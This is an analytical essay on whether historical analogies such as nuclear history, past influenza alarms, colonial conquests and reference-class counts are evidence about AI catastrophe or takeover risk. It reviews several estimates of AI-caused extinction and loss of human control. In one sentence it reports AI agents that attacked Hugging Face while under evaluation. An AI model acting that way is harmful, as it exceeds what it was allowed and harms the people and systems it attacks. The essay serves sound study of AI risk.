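The history of epidemics and reactors is not evidence about AI merely because similar arithmetic describes influenza, reactors and, more loosely, AI research. Whether it is evidence depends on how people use it. Hatz's review shows how scholars use nuclear history.

### How scholars use nuclear history

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. She included 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, and sorted them by the problem they address. Some are about how societies first try to control a powerful new technology, and others are about how rival states can compete over it without a catastrophe. A third group covers the design of international bodies and agreements, and a newer group borrows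 from the safety rules for nuclear power stations.

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful in several ways even if the two are not closely similar, in response to critics who often object that they are too different to compare. Scholars can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to say exactly where AI differs. They can also draw cautionary lessons from it, for example that a policy that worked for uranium would probably fail for software. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because American officials in 1946 seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body.

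These uses are real, but the comparisons provide little evidence about AI. A fact supports a claim only if the fact would be less likely if the claim were false, and the Baruch Plan would have failed in 1946 whether or not AI can become dangerous. Its failure is some evidence of how rival governments behave, but it is relevant to AI only if governments face a similar choice again.

Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of an arms race with features of a race for a patent. In the model, spending on safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The warning is useful, but it follows from the model's assumptions, and nuclear history only suggested some of them. Similarly, the case against an "IAEA for AI" rests mostly on facts about software.

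Hatz's method also favours a positive answer. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so a scholar who studied the nuclear past and found nothing useful there would probably not be among the 43. She concedes that nuclear weapons are a single case and that nobody can know what would have happened if people had acted differently.

### Cases people remember because they escalated

A more serious weakness is that cases are selected by their outcomes. People remember Chernobyl because a reactor exploded and the 1918 influenza because tens of millions died. If they look only at such cases, they can't tell how often the same conditions end without a disaster.

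Suppose investigators study ten industrial disasters and find that managers had ignored a warning in nine of them. This is strong evidence that ignoring warnings is dangerous only if managers ignored warnings much less often at plants that had no disaster. The table shows two invented possibilities for an industry with 1,000 plants.

| | If 500 plants ignored warnings | If 900 plants ignored warnings |
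|---|---|---|
| Disasters among plants that ignored warnings | 9 of 500 (1.8%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| Disasters among the other plants | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

Ignoring a warning is associated with nine times the risk of an accident in the first industry and makes no difference in the second, yet the ten accident reports could be identical in both.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an online essay, has this weakness by design. It lists thirteen ways an artificial superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases where "a similar pattern has already caused serious harm". Its cases include Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew empires with small forces, and rats and snakes that wiped out native species on islands.

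Many similar ventures failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Most introduced animals also do less damage than the famous ones. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses data on island birds in which each introduced predatory mammal raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eating mammals did not raise it.

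The conquests still show that a small group with better weapons and organisation can defeat a much larger society. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks it impossible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely an AI system is to do the same.

Selection can also make the past look too safe, because nobody would be here to count a disaster that had killed everyone. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a reason the historical record may understate natural risks.

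### The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009

Early in 1976 a new swine influenza infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Experts thought the virus was related to the 1918 virus. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, at a cost of $135 million, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. But the outbreak never spread beyond the base. In December the government halted the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated.

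The 2009 influenza alarm was only partly false. A new virus appeared in North America in April and spread around the world, as experts had warned, but it was much milder than governments had feared. It killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, according to later estimates. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million.

Neither outcome shows that the warning was unreasonable. Someone who gives a pandemic a 10% chance expects no pandemic nine times in ten. It is better to ask whether the precaution's likely benefits outweighed its drawbacks, given the evidence available at the time.

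In 1976, a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 would have killed more than a million Americans at the old death rate. Antibiotics would have saved many of them, so suppose the toll were 500,000. If the chance of such a pandemic was 2% and the vaccine could have prevented half the deaths, then vaccination would have saved

0.02 × 0.5 × 500,000 = 5,000 lives

on average, at $27,000 each. The probability, the death toll and the vaccine's effectiveness are guesses, but they would have to be much too high before the plan looked foolish.

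The decision to start injecting people in October is harder to defend, because by then eight months had passed without an outbreak anywhere else. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it. The alarm was reasonable, but officials gave too little weight to later evidence.

An outbreak can die out by chance even when R0 is above 1, so the outcome also does not prove that the virus could not have spread. If R0 is 1.2 and the length of the illness varies widely from person to person, a simple model gives a 1/1.2, or 83%, chance that the chain of infections started by one case dies out.

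A long enough run of false alarms should make listeners begin to doubt a forecaster. If someone issues ten independent warnings and correctly gives each a 10% chance, the probability that none comes true is 35%. With thirty warnings, it is only 4%.

A writer who knows only one outbreak will favour early action if it is the 1918 influenza and waiting if it is the 1976 swine flu. The obvious remedy is to count all the cases.

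### Counting past cases

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. Including cases in which it did not happen reduces the bias that comes from choosing cases by their outcome.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, counted 85 wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters that killed at least 0.1% of people alive at the time. Eleven since 1500 killed at least 1% within a decade, so the chance of such an event was about 2% per year. Above 1%, the frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so an event that kills 10% of humanity would have a chance of about 0.2% per year, or 5% in 25 years.

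The count has known faults. The rate appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because records improved, and there have been few such catastrophes since about 1960. Extending the same rule to an event that kills everyone would give about a 1% chance in 50 years, but no recorded event has come close to that scale, so the rule is untested there.

Most of the disasters that writers compare with AI are too small for this class. The 1918 influenza qualifies if it killed 40 million people, about 2.1% of the world's population, but not if it killed 17 million, about 0.9%. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed less than 0.01% of humanity, and Chernobyl killed far fewer. The Manhattan Project and Chernobyl are therefore famous more for what they might have led to, or for how they happened, than for their death tolls.

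Steinhardt notes that none of the many technologies developed so far has caused a catastrophe by his definition, which should lower our estimate of the risk from AI. But he also finds that AI shares features with the things that have caused catastrophes. Like a pathogen, it can copy itself and adapt, and like an army, it may be able to coordinate and seek power. He expects AI to add ten percentage points to the historical rate of 5% over 25 years, an estimate based on his judgement about AI rather than on the count of past catastrophes.

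Freitas-Groff compares several reference classes for human extinction caused by AI that surpasses people at most mental work. The table gives his averages for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Deaths caused by existing AI systems, extrapolated | 0.07% | 0.14% |
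| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% |

In the first column, the highest estimate is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The method of averaging matters too. The ordinary average of 1% and 0.0001% is about 0.5%, while their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.01%. When Freitas-Groff combines the classes, he gets about 4% with the ordinary average and 0.03% with the geometric average. The individual estimates he takes seriously range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

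Even within one class, the result depends on which species are counted. After humans spread around the world, about 67% of the genera (groups of related species) of large animals died out. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the rate is therefore 67%, but this counts only the most destructive intelligent animal. Other great apes are intelligent too and have not caused any known extinctions. Dividing 67% by the four genera of great apes gives 17%, and dividing it by the 72 genera of primates gives 0.9%.

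The estimate for earlier inventions has a different problem, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for events that have never happened. After n harmless cases, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven harmless cases give an estimate of about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%. His own estimates cover nearly the same range, depending on whether he counts broad categories of invention or individual inventions. The answer therefore depends largely on the starting assumption and on how he divides up the past.

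Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate of the risk. His second point is convincing, because a person who puts the risk at 10% probably thinks advanced AI resembles a new species more than a new product, and a critic can argue about that comparison directly.

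He also estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. On his figures, a large loss of human control is much more likely than extinction, so a low estimate of extinction risk does not by itself justify complacency.

### History as a reason for calm

Sceptics also use history. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that history contains no true singularities. He lists the seven events that came closest: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of people, crops and diseases after 1492, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Each changed the world, but institutions eventually adapted. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable but still sees a small chance of something without precedent.

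Whether institutions adapted depends on whose institutions we consider. European states absorbed the changes after 1492, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive them. Makrehchi also chose the seven cases to illustrate a point, so they are not a proper sample. Even if we accept all seven, Freitas-Groff's formula leaves a chance of about 6% that the eighth is different.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world profoundly but slowly. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these obstacles to slow AI's effects even if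 its abilities improve quickly. They do not think self-improvement would change this, because an AI system cannot remove the obstacles by redesigning itself.

This is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth. It is weaker about accidents, because it assumes that risks appear when people deploy AI rather than while they develop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still being evaluated.

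Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes are costly, citing software for predicting blood poisoning that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace. It points to a survey in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It adds that AI companies can use their own systems immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop an intelligence explosion from starting. Each side is choosing a reference class, and the better choice depends on whether the question is about AI's effect on medicine (hospitals) or the speed of AI research (AI companies).

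*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the related objection that a change can arrive gradually and still be unprecedented. This is correct, because slow adoption gives people more time to respond but doesn't help them predict what they will face.

People who expect an intelligence explosion sometimes say that an unprecedented process would have no precedent. This answers the claim that AI must be safe because nothing like it has happened before, since the first nuclear reactor had no human precedent either.

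But perpetual-motion machines also have no precedent, because they are impossible. We can't tell from the lack of a precedent whether an intelligence explosion is more like the reactor or the perpetual-motion machine. The comparison with the reactor removes one argument against the danger without adding any in favour, so anyone who thinks the danger is real still needs evidence about AI itself. Physicists in 1939 had direct evidence about chain reactions because they could measure the neutrons that fission released.

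### Hanson and Yudkowsky on analogy

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same problem in a series of blog posts. Hanson said he was using abstractions from the economics of growth, not arguing by analogy. In those abstractions, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry shared important features, and he thought machine minds might be the next case. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that such abstractions leave out most details of each case but work if they keep the ones that matter.

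Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered the next day that Hanson first had to explain why AI belonged in the same category as farming and industry. If a machine that redesigns itself is a different kind of thing, the growth rates of past economies may not apply to it. The dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* gives an example of this kind of reasoning. If many people sleep for eight hours, the next person probably will too, but we should be less confident about a cat.

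In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson replied that everything is new at some point, and that people always make sense of new things with ideas they learned from old ones. Yudkowsky did this too, since he formed his preferred concept, optimisation (how effectively a process searches for good solutions), by thinking about evolution and human inventors. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson added that a similarity that looks superficial to one person may look structural to someone who knows the relevant theory.

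Hanson was right that reasoning about AI requires borrowing ideas from other cases, and Yudkowsky that the choice of ideas needs a defence. Economists had tested Hanson's theories for decades, but on economies where people did the thinking. The three great changes he listed are also too few to show whether a fourth would follow the same pattern.

Researchers who estimate r, the returns to research effort, now combine the two approaches. They use the equation from the economics of innovation, as Hanson would, to ask what happens when software does the research, which was Yudkowsky's concern. The equation allows either slower growth or an explosion, so the choice of theory no longer determines the answer.

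### A test for historical comparisons

Readers can check a historical comparison by stating the shared mechanism without mentioning AI or the earlier case, then looking for it in both. "People assumed that a system would stay stable in conditions they had never measured" is a mechanism they can look for. They can't check "Chernobyl shows that AI could run away" this way because it includes no mechanism. Stating the mechanism also prevents confusion between different comparisons, such as those based on the growth of neutrons in a pile and on the jump in explosive power, which Grace treats separately.

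The next step is to look for differences that would reverse the conclusion, though most would not. The difference between AI software and uranium metal matters a great deal for inspections but hardly at all for whether two rivals will race. A more important difference is that St. Louis could protect itself by closing its theatres, whereas a company that pauses alone can't protect itself from its competitors' systems, so advice that suited the city could be poor for the company.

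The step people most neglect when drawing historical comparisons is looking for a case in which the same mechanism was present and nothing terrible happened. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, became natural nuclear reactors. Groundwater slowed the neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going. The reaction stopped when its heat drove off the water and restarted after the rock cooled. This cycle repeated for hundreds of thousands of years without a disaster like Chernobyl.

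Oklo and Chernobyl both had a self-sustaining chain reaction, but losing water weakened the reaction at Oklo and strengthened it at Chernobyl. Comparing them shows that a self-sustaining process does not always run away, and that we also need to know whether its effects speed it up or slow it down. Comparing the Chernobyl reactor with other RBMK reactors narrows the cause further. The others had similar control rods and steam feedback but did not explode, because they never combined those faults with such a low reserve of rods and the other conditions on the night of the accident.

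A useful case for AI research appears early in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. His laboratory produced the computer mouse and an early form of linked documents, but this did not lead to runaway progress, and in the 1970s the team lost much of its funding and many of its members.

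Someone who expects an intelligence explosion should be able to explain why AI would turn out differently from Engelbart's tools. The best explanation is that his tools helped people with a small part of the research, while AI systems may come to do nearly all of it. If that difference matters most, the share of research that still needs people is a better warning sign than any resemblance to the 1918 influenza or Chernobyl.
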